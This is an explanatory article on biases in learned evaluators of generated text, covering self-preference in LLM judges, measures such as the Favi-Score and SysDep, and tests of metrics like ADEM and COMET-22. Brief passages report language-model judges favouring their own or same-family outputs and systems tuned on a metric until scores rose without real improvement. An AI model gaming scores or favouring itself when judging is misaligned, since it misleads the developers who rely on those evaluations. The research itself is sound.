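# Biases in learned evaluators of generated text: favouritism toward familiar systems and the influence of pretraining style

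## What is a learned evaluator, and when is its preference a bias?

A learned evaluator is a trained model that gives a quality score, or a preference between two candidates, to text that another system generated. People who build translation systems, summarisers and chatbots use these models in place of human raters, who cost too much to consult about every version of a system. The three main kinds are trained metrics, reward models and language-model judges. All of them make mistakes, and some of the mistakes are systematic. One is favouritism toward familiar systems, where the evaluator gives higher scores to outputs from a system it learned from, or shares an origin with, than to equally good outputs from elsewhere. Another is the influence of pretraining style, where the evaluator gives text a lower score because its style differs from that of the general text on which the evaluator's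 underlying model first trained.

### From counting words to training models

Older automatic scores mostly counted words. BLEU, developed for machine translation, counts the short word sequences that an output shares with a reference (a text, usually written by a person, that is treated as a correct answer) and penalises outputs that are too short. This is tolerable in translation, where a sentence has a limited number of reasonable renderings, but conversation allows many more reasonable replies. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*. One speaker asks what to do tonight and the other suggests a movie. The reference reply is enthusiastic about a film on Turing. A chatbot's reply of "Nah, let's do something active" is sensible, but it shares no words with the reference, so BLEU scores it as a failure.

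The same problem appears in larger samples. Across 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations, Lowe and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.08 between human ratings and a BLEU variant that counts sequences of up to two words, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 a perfect one. In question answering, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) found in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* that 56% of 1,455 distinct answers were correct according to human raters but scored below 0.5 on ROUGE-L, a related word-overlap score with a maximum of 1.

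A trained metric replaces the count with a model fitted to human ratings. The model takes in the context (such as a source sentence or the preceding conversation), the output and often a reference, and returns a number. Where human ratings are scarce, developers use substitutes. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025), a survey of evaluators that work without a reference, describes two. One is scores borrowed from a reference-based metric, and the other is crude labels that count the human text as good and a damaged copy of it as bad. Reference-free evaluators save the expense of writing references, but they also lose an external standard of comparison, so their own training has more influence on what they treat as good text.

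A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. Its training data usually consist of pairs in which someone preferred one response to the other, and training pushes the preferred response's number above its rival's. Arena, which runs a public leaderboard where users vote between two anonymous responses, has trained one on millions of such votes. To turn two scores r_A and r_B into a vote, one can compute

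P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)),

so only the difference between the scores matters.

A language-model judge is a general model instructed to grade text. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) describes the two usual formats, in which the judge either scores one response or gives a preference between two. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) uses a typical version of the second. Its prompt contains a user's request and two responses without system names, and asks for a justification of at most three sentences followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. The judge grades each pair in both orders, because judges often favour the response in a particular position, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this way of grading and already listed "self-enhancement bias",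 now more often called self-preference, among its possible faults.

### What can enter at each stage

Most learned evaluators begin as a base model, pretrained to predict a large body of general text. Developers then fit that model to ratings or preferences and use it to evaluate new outputs, and problems can arise at each step.

Pretraining teaches a model which words and styles are probable, and later fitting does not erase this. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, starting from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". These models differed in values, but preferences about style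 could be inherited in the same way. *Judging the Judges* (2026) raises the possibility that judges' formatting preferences disadvantage models whose training text contained little markdown, the markup used for headings, bold type and bulleted lists.

At the fitting stage, the evaluator learns from particular people's ratings of particular systems' outputs. If a weak system in the rated data often uses a particular phrase, that phrase predicts low ratings, and the evaluator may penalise it even when a much better system uses it. The evaluator can also learn the raters' tastes. Lowe and colleagues report that people tend to rate short replies more highly, since short replies are often generic and fit almost any conversation. They rebalanced their training data by length so that their metric could not rely on length. A language-model judge may skip task-specific fitting, in which case its preferences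 come from its developer's general training.

People then use the trained evaluator to grade text, often from systems that did not exist when the ratings were collected. Arena lists this among the difficulties of keeping a reward model current, along with users' changing idea of a good response. Developers may also have used the same evaluator to help build some of the new systems.

### When a preference counts as a bias

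A judge that scores its own text above a rival's may simply be right. The definition of bias therefore has to hold quality fixed. Let q be the quality that human raters assign to an output, and let A and B be two sources, or two styles. The bias toward A is

b = E[score | A, q] − E[score | B, q],

where E stands for the average over many outputs. If b is zero, the evaluator treats equally good outputs from A and B alike on average. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng put the same idea in words in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024): self-preference means that a judge scores its own outputs higher while human annotators consider them equal.

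*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated judge whose score is 0.8 times the human score, plus a bonus of 0.25 for its own text. At a human score of 0.5, the judge gives its own output 0.65 and another model's 0.4, so b is 0.25. If the judge's own outputs average 0.8 in quality and the rest average 0.5, the raw gap in scores grows to 0.49, of which 0.24 reflects the difference in quality. If the judge's outputs were worse than the rest, the bonus could offset the difference in quality and make the raw averages look equal.

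This matters because self-preference often increases with a model's size and capability (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*), and stronger models also tend to write better answers. General leniency is less of a worry because a judge that adds 0.1 to every score adds it to both terms of b, so it cancels.

Random error is a separate matter again. It averages out over enough outputs and b does not. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, treat human ratings as unbiased but noisy and automatic metrics as biased but steady. For BLEURT, a trained metric, they looked at pairs of translation systems from a 2019 competition and estimated how often it disagreed with human raters about which system was better. The rate was 12.8%, and 10.8 points of that would have remained with unlimited test sentences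 and noiseless human labels. (Their "bias" covers any lasting misordering, whatever its cause, so it is broader than b.)

Consistency across repeated runs doesn't rule out bias either. A judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly repeatable. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, scored above 0.95 for repeatability even though their verdicts depended heavily on the order of the responses.

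An evaluator may simply be less accurate on unfamiliar text. *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems* (2022) notes that metrics perform differently across systems and domains. This need not involve bias, since scores for the unfamiliar text could just scatter more widely around the right value, but in practice lower accuracy and bias are hard to separate. Many trained metrics minimise squared error, which pulls predictions toward the average rating wherever the model has little to go on. If that happens to B's text and not to A's, B's best outputs get lower scores than A's equally good ones, and B's worst outputs get higher scores than A's equally bad ones. So b can be negative for B at one quality level and positive at another, and a strong new system would be underrated most.

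All of this uses human ratings as the standard, and they are unreliable. Han and Kim say that the votes in their own data reflect what voters prefer, not what is correct. If an evaluator overrates confident but wrong text as much as its raters do, its b is zero.

### Why a high correlation is not enough

Researchers usually support an evaluator by reporting how well its scores correlate with human ratings, either across single outputs or across systems. The output-level correlation pairs each output's score with its human rating. The system-level correlation first averages the scores and ratings for each system, so a comparison of ten systems rests on ten pairs. Averaging cancels much of the random error, so the system-level correlation can be much higher. The dialogue metric of Lowe and colleagues reached 0.44 on single replies and 0.95 across systems. But there were only four "systems",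 one of them human writers, and Wei and Jia warn that a single very good or very bad system can inflate a system-level correlation.

For judges that give verdicts instead of scores, the corresponding measures are Cohen's kappa, which is agreement beyond chance, and Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. For both, 1 means perfect agreement. Han and Kim ran five judges on 4,000 pairs of responses that users had already voted on. Median kappa was only 0.22, partly because each pair had a single vote. Tau for the rankings of nine systems ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 depending on the judge. A judge that agrees weakly with humans on individual verdicts can therefore rank systems almost as humans do, or produce a ranking only weakly related to theirs.

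Neither kind of figure rules out a bias. Correlation measures whether scores rise with ratings, so adding a constant to every score does not change it. Chaganty and colleagues note that even with a perfectly correlated metric, one would not know the true average quality, because the scores could still be shifted by an unknown constant, which only human ratings can determine. Inflating the scores of one system among fifteen changes the correlation only slightly, and if the increase is smaller than the gap to the next-highest system, the ranking does not change.

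*A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) examines XCOMET, the best trained metric in a 2023 translation metrics competition, which had a correlation of 0.65 with human ratings on single Chinese-to-English segments. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to a human rating of −5.2 for the system that humans liked best, but −10.2 for the one they liked least. More negative ratings mean more and worse errors.

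Part of that gap would appear without any favouritism, because when a metric is noisy, a middling score is more likely to be too high by chance for a poor system than for a good one. The effect on the ranking is harder to explain by noise. XCOMET placed the worst of the fifteen systems twelfth, above three that human raters preferred.

A bias can also be hard to detect when it favours systems that really are better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a Google model, tied for the best rank correlation (tau) in Han and Kim's study. In head-to-head contests, it favoured Google's systems 15.5 percentage points more often than voters did, and Anthropic's 11 points less often. Voters had already put Google's systems near the top and Anthropic's at the bottom, so exaggerating the gap barely lowered the judge's tau. The exaggeration may not be favouritism, because Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, showed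 almost the same pattern, and a judge more consistent than individual voters would exaggerate real differences in the same way.

### Where the scores decide things

A given b matters more when the differences between systems are small, as they are on leaderboards. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that three different models came first on the benchmark MT-Bench depending on which of five judges did the scoring. One of them, Qwen, tied for first place when Qwen was the judge but came last by the consensus of the panel. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models also distort rankings, by giving disproportionately high scores to the responses of certain models.

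Arena nonetheless uses its reward model on its public leaderboards. On 30 July 2026, it introduced provisional "AutoEval" scores for new models without enough human votes. In Arena's own test on models released after the training data ended, the reward model's scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with live human scores. The reward model picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when they were over 10 points apart. When models are within 5 points of each other, even live votes cannot determine their order.

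Ito and colleagues describe how evaluators are also used to discard poor training examples and to choose the best of several candidate outputs before a user sees any. Leaderboards don't show the effects of these uses. A filter that marks down an informal style will discard informal examples that human raters would have kept, and the next model will learn from what is left.

In reinforcement learning the score is the target, so the system under training changes until its outputs score well, whether or not they have improved. This can happen even with a metric based on word counts, such as ROUGE. Chaganty and colleagues recall a summarisation competition in which developers tuned their systems on ROUGE until the scores matched those of human-written summaries, while human evaluators saw hardly any improvement.

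## How can favouritism be told apart from a deserved high score?

To find out whether a high score is deserved, researchers collect human ratings and automatic scores for the same outputs of several systems, then check whether the evaluator differs from the human ratings equally for every system. A group at ZHAW, a Swiss university, published two such measures in 2024. The Favi-Score is for preferences between two systems' outputs, and SysDep (system dependence) is for numerical scores.

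### Errors that lean one way

von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2024), in *Favi-Score*, start from a set of inputs that two systems, A and B, have both answered. For each input, a human rater prefers A's output, prefers B's or calls a tie, and the automatic evaluator does the same. (With a metric that gives numbers, the output with the higher number wins.) Their worked example has 1,000 inputs:

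| | Evaluator prefers A | Evaluator has a tie | Evaluator prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans prefer A** | 360 | 180 | 60 | 600 |
| **Humans have a tie** | 20 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| **Humans prefer B** | 90 | 90 | 120 | 300 |
| **Total** | 470 | 310 | 220 | 1,000 |

The evaluator agrees with the humans on the 520 inputs along the diagonal. The other 480 are errors, and every error helps one of the two systems. Turning a human preference for A into a tie helps B. Turning it into a preference for B helps B twice as much, because A loses a win and B gains one. So an error that involves a tie costs 1 and a full reversal costs 2, with a plus sign if it helps A and a minus sign if it helps B. The Favi-Score is the average cost per error:

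Φ = (sum of the signed costs) / (number of errors).

It runs from −2, where every error is a reversal in B's favour, to 2, where every error is a reversal in A's favour. In the example, the errors that help B add up to −(180 + 40) − 2 × 60 = −340, and those that help A add up to (20 + 90) + 2 × 90 = 290. The sum is −50, which divided by the 480 errors gives −0.104, a slight lean toward B. The lean is slight because, although more errors help B (280 against 200), more of the reversals, which count double, help A (90 against 60).

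Φ can be calculated more quickly as the change in A's winning margin divided by the number of errors, because the value assigned to each error is the amount it shifts that margin. Humans gave A a margin of 600 − 300 = 300 wins and the evaluator gave it 470 − 220 = 250, so Φ is again (250 − 300)/480 = −0.104. If Φ is zero, the two margins are equal, however many errors the evaluator makes.

A small error rate can distort a comparison more than a large one if the errors all favour the same system. Von Däniken and colleagues describe an evaluator that errs on 10% of inputs, always in favour of a system that humans find slightly worse. Suppose humans prefer A on 470 of 1,000 inputs and B on 530. The evaluator turns 100 of B's wins into wins for A, so A now wins by 570 to 430, although the evaluator agrees with humans 90% of the time. Another evaluator that made 400 errors, 200 in each direction,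 would agree with humans only 60% of the time but still produce the human result of 470 to 530.

The study tested real metrics for chatbots, summaries and translations, and all of them showed some favouritism. The Favi-Score tended to be larger where a metric put two systems in the wrong order, but the correlation was modest (−0.25 between the size of the score and getting the order right). The share of single outputs on which metric and humans agreed had practically no correlation with the Favi-Score (−0.01). BERTScore, which compares texts through a language model's internal representations of their words, matched human preferences on the factual consistency of summaries only 5% of the time, presumably because raters called many ties and BERTScore hardly ever does. It still put 79% of system pairs in the right order.

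A high Favi-Score does not always mean a bad ranking, either. On one set of translations, GPT-3.5, used as a judge, had the most lopsided errors of six evaluators, with an average score of 0.229, but ordered 85% of system pairs correctly. BLEU had a slightly lower average, 0.21, but ordered only 70% correctly. This is partly because Φ is an average per error. An evaluator that makes two errors in 1,000, both reversals in A's favour, gets the maximum of 2, the same as the evaluator above that made 100. The score should therefore be reported with an accuracy figure.

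Random error also changes Φ. Suppose humans prefer A on 600 inputs and B on 400, and an evaluator reverses a fifth of all verdicts at random. A loses 120 wins and gains 80, because the stronger system has more wins to lose. Its margin drops from 200 to 120, and Φ is −80/200 = −0.4, as if the evaluator favoured B. In the 480-error example, if errors were equally likely on every input and split evenly between the two wrong verdicts, Φ would be −0.45. The actual value of −0.104 is closer to zero, so this evaluator leans toward A compared with random error. On the inputs that humans judged to be ties, however, it leans toward B, with 40 verdicts for B and 20 for A. The whole table is therefore a better guide than Φ alone to whether an evaluator treats equally good outputs alike.

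### A human translation near the bottom

The best-known use of the Favi-Score concerns COMET-22, a trained metric for translation. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) ranked COMET-22 second among the 20 main entries in the metrics competition run by WMT, an annual conference on machine translation.

von Däniken and colleagues took nine sets of English–German translations from that competition. Eight came from machines, and the ninth, called ref-B, came from a human translator. COMET-22 used another human translation as its reference. For each pair of systems, the researchers tested whether one won significantly more often than the other, first with the experts' preferences and then with COMET-22's. The two results matched for 61.1% of the pairs.

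Experts put ref-B in the top group with a system called Online-W, but COMET-22 ranked ref-B far lower, and ref-B had a negative Favi-Score against all eight opponents. COMET-22 also ranked a system called QUARTZ well above its place in the human ranking. The experts' scores, which count weighted errors per segment, were 0.91 for ref-B and 1.34 for QUARTZ. Lopsided errors also hurt M2M100, a multilingual model, but this did not affect the ranking because experts had already put it last, with a score of 2.82.

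Some of the mismatch between COMET-22 and the experts comes from ties. The experts preferred Online-W to a system called JDExploreAcademy on 24.1% of segments and the reverse on 18.6%, a margin of 5.5 points, and rated the rest as ties. COMET-22, which almost never gives two translations the same score, preferred Online-W on 57.5% and JDExploreAcademy on 42.2%, a margin of 15.3 points. Von Däniken and colleagues treat this as an undeserved boost for Online-W, and COMET-22's margin would indeed look much stronger in a significance test. But with ties excluded, Online-W won 56% of the experts' comparisons and 58% of COMET-22's. The metric mostly split the experts' ties in the same proportion as the experts split the other segments, which makes it overconfident but shows little favouritism.

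Ties can't explain why ref-B, a human translation, lost to systems that experts had placed below it. One possible cause is COMET-22's training data. The metric combines two models, and its developers trained one of them on Direct Assessments, in which raters give each translation a single number. According to Freitag and colleagues, such ratings are unreliable for good translations and put human translators below machines, and a metric trained on them could learn to do the same. Training data is probably not the whole explanation, since BLEU, which has no training, also rated ref-B very poorly. Both metrics compare each translation with the other human translation, and ref-B's translator may have chosen different words.

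QUARTZ's translations may have been selected for features that COMET-22 also rewards, because the system sampled 200 candidates per sentence and kept the one that automatic quality estimators scored highest. The Favi-Score would be the same whether or not this is true, since it only measures which system gained from the errors.

### What human rating does a metric score stand for?

Reducing scores to preferences loses information about how far apart two outputs are. In their work on system dependence, von Däniken and colleagues keep the scores and estimate the human rating that each one corresponds to. If a metric treats all systems alike, a score of 0.7 should correspond to the same average human rating whichever system produced the text.

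They estimate this with isotonic regression, which considers every curve that never falls and picks the one with the smallest squared distance from the data. For example, suppose four translations have metric scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and human ratings of −8, −4, −6 and −2. The ratings at 0.7 and 0.8 are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, −5, and the fitted values are −8, −5, −5 and −2. Isotonic regression suits the problem because a higher metric score should mean a better translation, but there's no reason to expect a straight line.

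The researchers fit one curve, f_G, to the outputs of all systems together, and a separate curve, f_k, to the outputs of each system k. The expected deviation of system k is

ED(k) = average of f_G(m) − average of f_k(m),

where m runs over the metric scores of that system's outputs. The first average is the human rating one would predict from the metric without knowing which system wrote the text. The second comes to the average rating that humans actually gave the system. A positive deviation therefore means that the metric overrates the system, and a negative one that it underrates it. SysDep is the largest deviation minus the smallest, which is the worst distortion that could affect a comparison of two systems.

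They applied this to XCOMET, using Chinese–English translations from the 2023 competition and expert ratings of 1,177 segments from each system. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponds to a human rating of −5.2 on the curve for Lan-BridgeMT and −10.2 on the curve for NLLB-Greedy. The table shows six of the fifteen systems.

| System | Average expert rating | Rating predicted from XCOMET | Expected deviation | Rank by experts | Rank by XCOMET |
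|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan-BridgeMT | −2.100 | −2.920 | −0.820 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT4-5shot | −2.305 | −2.800 | −0.494 | 2 | 1 |
| ONLINE-A | −3.785 | −3.812 | −0.027 | 6 | 8 |
| ONLINE-Y | −3.792 | −3.479 | 0.313 | 7 | 6 |
| ONLINE-M | −5.433 | −4.907 | 0.526 | 12 | 15 |
| NLLB-Greedy | −6.574 | −4.578 | 1.996 | 15 | 12 |

SysDep is 1.996 − (−0.820), or about 2.82. This is more than half of the 4.47-point gap between the best and worst systems in the experts' ratings.

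Whether a deviation changes a system's rank depends on the deviations of the systems ranked near it. XCOMET underrated both of the top systems, but it underrated Lan-BridgeMT by 0.33 points more. Experts had rated Lan-BridgeMT only 0.21 points higher than the other system, so the two changed places. ONLINE-A had the smallest deviation of all fifteen systems but still fell two places, because XCOMET overrated the two systems just below it. ONLINE-M was overrated but fell from 12th to last, because the three systems below it were overrated by more, about 1.5 to 2 points.

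### Favouritism or a weak metric?

Chance alone will produce some spread in the deviations. To measure this, von Däniken and colleagues randomly split the ratings of a single system into halves ten times and treated the twenty halves as separate systems. On Chinese–English, XCOMET's largest SysDep from such splits was 0.68, well below the 2.82 between real systems. On English–German, which had only 460 rated segments per system, the figures were much closer, at 2.44 for the splits and 2.83 for real systems. For a few metrics on that language pair, the splits produced a larger spread than the real systems did.

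The check compares two halves of one system's output, which have the same quality, so it misses an error that can arise when quality differs. If a metric carried no information, its curve f_G would be flat. It would predict the same rating for every system, underrating the good ones and overrating the bad ones. SysDep would then equal the whole gap between the best and worst human averages, even though the metric favoured no system.

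The competition included a dummy metric of nearly this kind, which gives each system a number based on its name and adds random noise. Its SysDep on Chinese–English was 4.53. BLEU's was 4.23, which suggests that most of BLEU's system dependence comes from its weakness as a metric. GEMBA-MQM, a prompted language-model judge, had the lowest value, 1.58. XCOMET's 2.82 probably reflects a mixture of weakness and favouritism, since it underrates the best systems and overrates the worst, as a noisy metric would.

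One way to detect favouritism is to compare systems that experts rated about equally, because a weak metric should misjudge these by similar amounts. On English–German, ZengHuiMT and NLLB-Greedy had expert averages of −9.26 and −9.54, but XCOMET's deviations for them were −0.13 and 1.14. Low quality can't explain NLLB-Greedy's higher deviation, because the worst system, AIRC at −14.23, had a deviation of only 0.57. Another way is to compare metrics on the same system. GEMBA-MQM's deviation for NLLB-Greedy on this language pair was −0.14, compared with XCOMET's 1.14.

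In all three language pairs of the study, the system XCOMET overrated most was either NLLB-Greedy or NLLB-MBR-BLEU, which both rely on the multilingual translation model No Language Left Behind. This looks like real favouritism toward that model's output, although the evidence is uneven. The English–German sample is small, and on Hebrew–English an unrelated system with the same expert average as NLLB-Greedy had a deviation of 0.97, close to NLLB-Greedy's 1.08.

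### Versions for judges and reward models

Researchers have since adapted the idea to general chatbots, where the ratings usually take the form of votes. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, had 48 evaluators score the responses of 63 systems to 500 difficult prompts. Eight of the evaluators were reward models, and the other 40 were ten language models, each prompted in four ways. The bias of an evaluator toward system A is

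B(A) = average over opponents of (A's win rate by the evaluator − A's win rate by human votes).

Unlike the Favi-Score, B is not an average per error, so an evaluator with few errors gets a small B even if all of them favour the same system. This makes B closer to the practical effect on a leaderboard.

The raw figure needs correcting because many judges exaggerate the differences between systems. When humans preferred one system about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B as a judge tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Such a judge has a positive B for every strong system and a negative B for every weak one. Gera and colleagues therefore fit an S-shaped curve for each judge, which maps human win rates to that judge's typical win rates, and measure bias as the deviation from the curve. If the curve maps a human win rate of 80% to 92% and the judge gives A 95%, the bias is 3 points, while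 the raw figure is 15.

Biases remained after the correction. Most judges overrated the model Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. GPT-4-0613, an early version of GPT-4, ranked 27th by human votes, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Judges whose bias varied more from system to system tended to produce worse rankings (correlation −0.56). Judges that exaggerated more tended to produce better rankings (0.55), so exaggeration seems to do little harm when the only aim is to put systems in order. A weakness of the study is that the human votes and the judges' scores come from different sets of prompts. The researchers assume that the sets are similar enough, but if GPT-4-0613 did worse on the judges' prompts, that would look like bias.

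Looking at systems one by one also reveals patterns that a rank correlation can miss. Han and Kim simulated judges that agreed with voters as often as their five real judges did but made their errors at random. Each real judge's rank correlation fell within the range the simulation produced, so with only nine systems, the ranking could not distinguish systematic bias from random error. But when they broke the results down by company, they found that all five judges rated systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than voters had.

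Where judges grade their own text, the usual tool is a regression. Spiliopoulou and colleagues model a judge's score as

score = a + β × (human score) + γ × (own text) + λ × (text from the same family),

where "own text" and "text from the same family" are 1 if true and 0 if not. The starting level a and the slope β differ between judges, so a lenient judge, or one that uses a narrow part of the scale, does not count as biased for that reason. What remains in γ is the extra score for the judge's own text at a given human score, much like b. Expected deviation works in the other direction, since it holds the metric score fixed and compares the human ratings.

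The direction affects which mistakes are likely. Noise in the metric makes weak systems look favoured under expected deviation, while noise in the human ratings makes strong systems look favoured under the regression. Suppose A's outputs have an average quality of 0.8 and B's an average of 0.5, and a fair judge reports each output's true quality. Suppose half of the variation in human ratings within each system is noise. An output of A that raters gave 0.65 was probably underrated, and the best estimate of its true quality is 0.725. An output of B with the same rating was probably overrated, and the best estimate is 0.575. At equal human scores, the fair judge therefore gives A's output 0.15 more on average, which the regression would report as bias. The same problem arises when a strong model grades its own answers.

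### How good are the human ratings?

This much noise is realistic. Spiliopoulou and colleagues had three trained annotators rate every response on up to six qualities, such as completeness and helpfulness. Their agreement beyond chance, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect), averaged only 0.28. The figure is low partly because most responses were good and received similar ratings, which makes chance agreement more likely. All three annotators gave the same rating 81% of the time. But the cases where ratings differ are the ones that separate good systems from slightly better ones. Averaging the three ratings reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

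Votes from the public are noisier still, and Han and Kim had only one for each pair of responses. Three of their judges, from three different companies, all disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of the pairs where all three picked a winner. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. The judges might share a bias, or the voter might have picked the worse response, in which case any competent judge would disagree. A single vote per pair isn't enough to tell which happened. The problem is smaller when comparing whole systems, because unusual votes average out. Among 23 pairs of systems with a clear human winner, the same three judges all picked the wrong system only once.

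Averaging ratings does not remove a bias that the raters share. Freitag and colleagues tested the same metrics against two kinds of human rating. In the first, mostly professional raters compared each translation with the original text. MetricX XXL, a large trained metric, came first, ordering 86% of system pairs as the raters did, while a variant of BLEU came 15th. In the second, crowd workers compared each translation with a human reference and did not need to know the original language. After quality checks had removed 63% of the crowd ratings, the BLEU variant came first with 67%, and MetricX XXL came 11th with 62%. The two kinds of rating covered different languages, so the comparison isn't exact, but Freitag and colleagues concluded that the crowd workers had probably matched surface wording without much attention to meaning, which is roughly what BLEU does.

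A measure of favouritism shares the weaknesses of the human ratings it relies on, and von Däniken and colleagues describe their score as relative to a particular set of ratings. The expert ratings in the COMET-22 case are better than most, since professional translators marked individual errors and saw the whole document, but only one of them rated each segment. The organisers later checked ref-B and found real mistakes in it, although the experts had already taken points off for the errors they had noticed. The expert ratings are still the best evidence that COMET-22 placed ref-B too low, but a second group of experts would be needed to establish by how much.

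The right answer is less clear with chatbots. Gera and colleagues point out that there is no single human preference, because some people want short answers and others want detailed ones. A judge that consistently prefers detail would have a positive bias toward wordy systems if the voters like brevity, but perhaps no bias with a different group of voters.

Both of the 2024 measures are limited in practice because they need many human ratings for every system in the comparison. The chatbot data for the Favi-Score had only 50 ratings per pair of systems, and with a single error the score can only be ±1 or ±2. A deviation measured on older systems is only a guide to how an evaluator will score a new, unrated system. Leave-one-system-out tests come closer to that situation because the evaluator scores a system that was missing from its training data. A small number of new ratings can also help.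 *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, a study from 2026, treats a gap between two systems estimated from metric scores alone as biased, and combines those scores with human ratings for some of the inputs.

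## Do trained metrics misjudge systems they were not trained on?

Researchers can test this by leaving a system out of a metric's training data and then having the metric score that system's output. Lowe and colleagues did so in 2017 with ADEM, their dialogue metric.

### ADEM and the missing source

Lowe and colleagues split the 4,104 rated replies in their Twitter dataset into 2,872 for training ADEM, 616 for tuning it and 616 for testing it. The replies came from four sources. TF-IDF and the Dual Encoder selected existing human replies from a collection, TF-IDF by matching words and the Dual Encoder with a neural network. HRED, another neural network, generated its own replies, and people wrote new ones for the study. Crowd workers gave each reply a single score from 1 to 5.

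To score a reply, ADEM turns the conversation so far, the reference reply and the reply itself into three vectors, c, r and r̂, and computes

score = (cᵀM r̂ + rᵀN r̂ − α) / β.

The first term measures how well the reply fits the conversation, and the second measures how closely it matches the reference. M and N are weight matrices trained to bring the scores close to the human ratings, and α and β are constants that put the initial scores on the 1-to-5 scale. On the test set, the metric's correlation with human ratings was 0.363 with only the first term, 0.360 with only the second, and 0.436 with both.

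The vectors come from a network called the encoder, which Lowe and colleagues pretrained as part of VHRED, a dialogue generator that extends HRED. The encoder learned by helping to predict the next message in a conversation, and was never trained on the ratings. ADEM therefore contained part of a model closely related to HRED, one of the systems it graded. The pretrained encoder alone did not make ADEM a useful metric, since the metric's scores had practically no correlation with human ratings (−0.01) before M and N were trained.

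For the leave-one-system-out test, Lowe and colleagues trained ADEM four times, leaving out one source each time. They then tested each version on the omitted source and on the whole test set.

| Source missing from training | Correlation on that source | Correlation on the whole test set |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.196 | 0.409 |
| Dual Encoder | 0.027 | 0.373 |
| HRED | 0.148 | 0.396 |
| Humans | 0.148 | 0.298 |
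| **Average** | **0.130** | **0.369** |

Lowe and colleagues conclude that ADEM can generalise to every source except the Dual Encoder. They find the HRED result particularly surprising because, without HRED, the training replies were all written by people. However, ADEM's encoder came from HRED's successor, which makes the result a little less surprising. The Dual Encoder may not be a real exception. The test set has only about 154 replies per source, so each correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.16, and even the gap between 0.027 and 0.196 could be due to chance.

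### How large is the loss?

The full ADEM's correlation of 0.436 comes from a test set that mixes all four sources, where a metric can raise its correlation by scoring replies from the better sources higher on average. The drop from 0.436 to the average of 0.130, more than two thirds, may therefore overstate how much correlation the metric loses on an unseen source. Suppose raters give one system's replies an average of 2 and another's an average of 3, with a standard deviation of 1 within each system. A metric that gave every reply from the first system a 2 and every reply from the second a 3 would have a correlation of about 0.45 over the two systems together, although its scores would not separate good replies from bad ones within either system.

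The right baseline for 0.130 would be ADEM's correlation on each single source when its training data also includes that source, but Lowe and colleagues don't report this.

*OpenMEVA* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested metrics on stories from five generators, with 200 stories per generator for each of two datasets and five ratings per story. Guan and Huang (2020) had trained one of these metrics, UNION, only on human-written stories and deliberately damaged copies of them, so all five generators were equally unfamiliar to it. On the dataset of short stories, UNION's correlation with human ratings was 0.41 over all generators together, but averaged 0.19 within single generators, ranging from 0.10 to 0.32. On the dataset of longer stories, the correlation was 0.33 overall and averaged 0.09 within generators. ADEM's proportional drop lies between these two, so a drop of that size can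 occur without any difference in familiarity.

Guan, Zhang and colleagues call this a test of "model drift", meaning a change in the systems being evaluated, and conclude that the metrics generalise poorly. The metrics' accuracy was indeed low and uneven, with one metric's correlation as low as −0.08 within a single generator. But none of the metrics had been trained on stories from any of the generators, so the test can't show whether such training would have helped.

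A fairer comparison for ADEM uses the whole test set for every version of the metric. The correlation averaged 0.369 when Lowe and colleagues left one source out of training, and was 0.384 when they instead removed a quarter of the training data at random. The difference is small, especially since their results for ADEM with all of the training data range from 0.395 to 0.436. It probably understates the loss on an unseen source, though, because three quarters of the test replies still come from sources in the training data.

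Leaving out the human replies hurt ADEM much more than leaving out any of the systems. Human replies had the highest ratings, so without them ADEM had fewer examples of good replies to learn from. The range of quality in the training data may matter as much as which systems produced it.

### Trained on poor text, tested on good text

Translation systems improve from year to year, so a metric trained on old ratings eventually has to grade translations better than most of those it learned from. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, call this quality drift. Their example is a metric trained on ratings from 2015 that can't distinguish the best systems of 2019.

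Sellam and colleagues built their own metric, BLEURT, by fine-tuning BERT, a pretrained language model, to predict human ratings from the reference and the translation together. In the full version, an extra round of pretraining comes before fine-tuning. They made about 6.5 million altered copies of 1.8 million Wikipedia passages by filling in blanks with BERT, translating passages into another language and back, and dropping words. They then trained the model to predict several automatic measures of how far each copy departed from the original, such as its BERTScore and whether it contradicted the original. This exposed the model to many kinds and degrees of damage before it was fine-tuned on human ratings.

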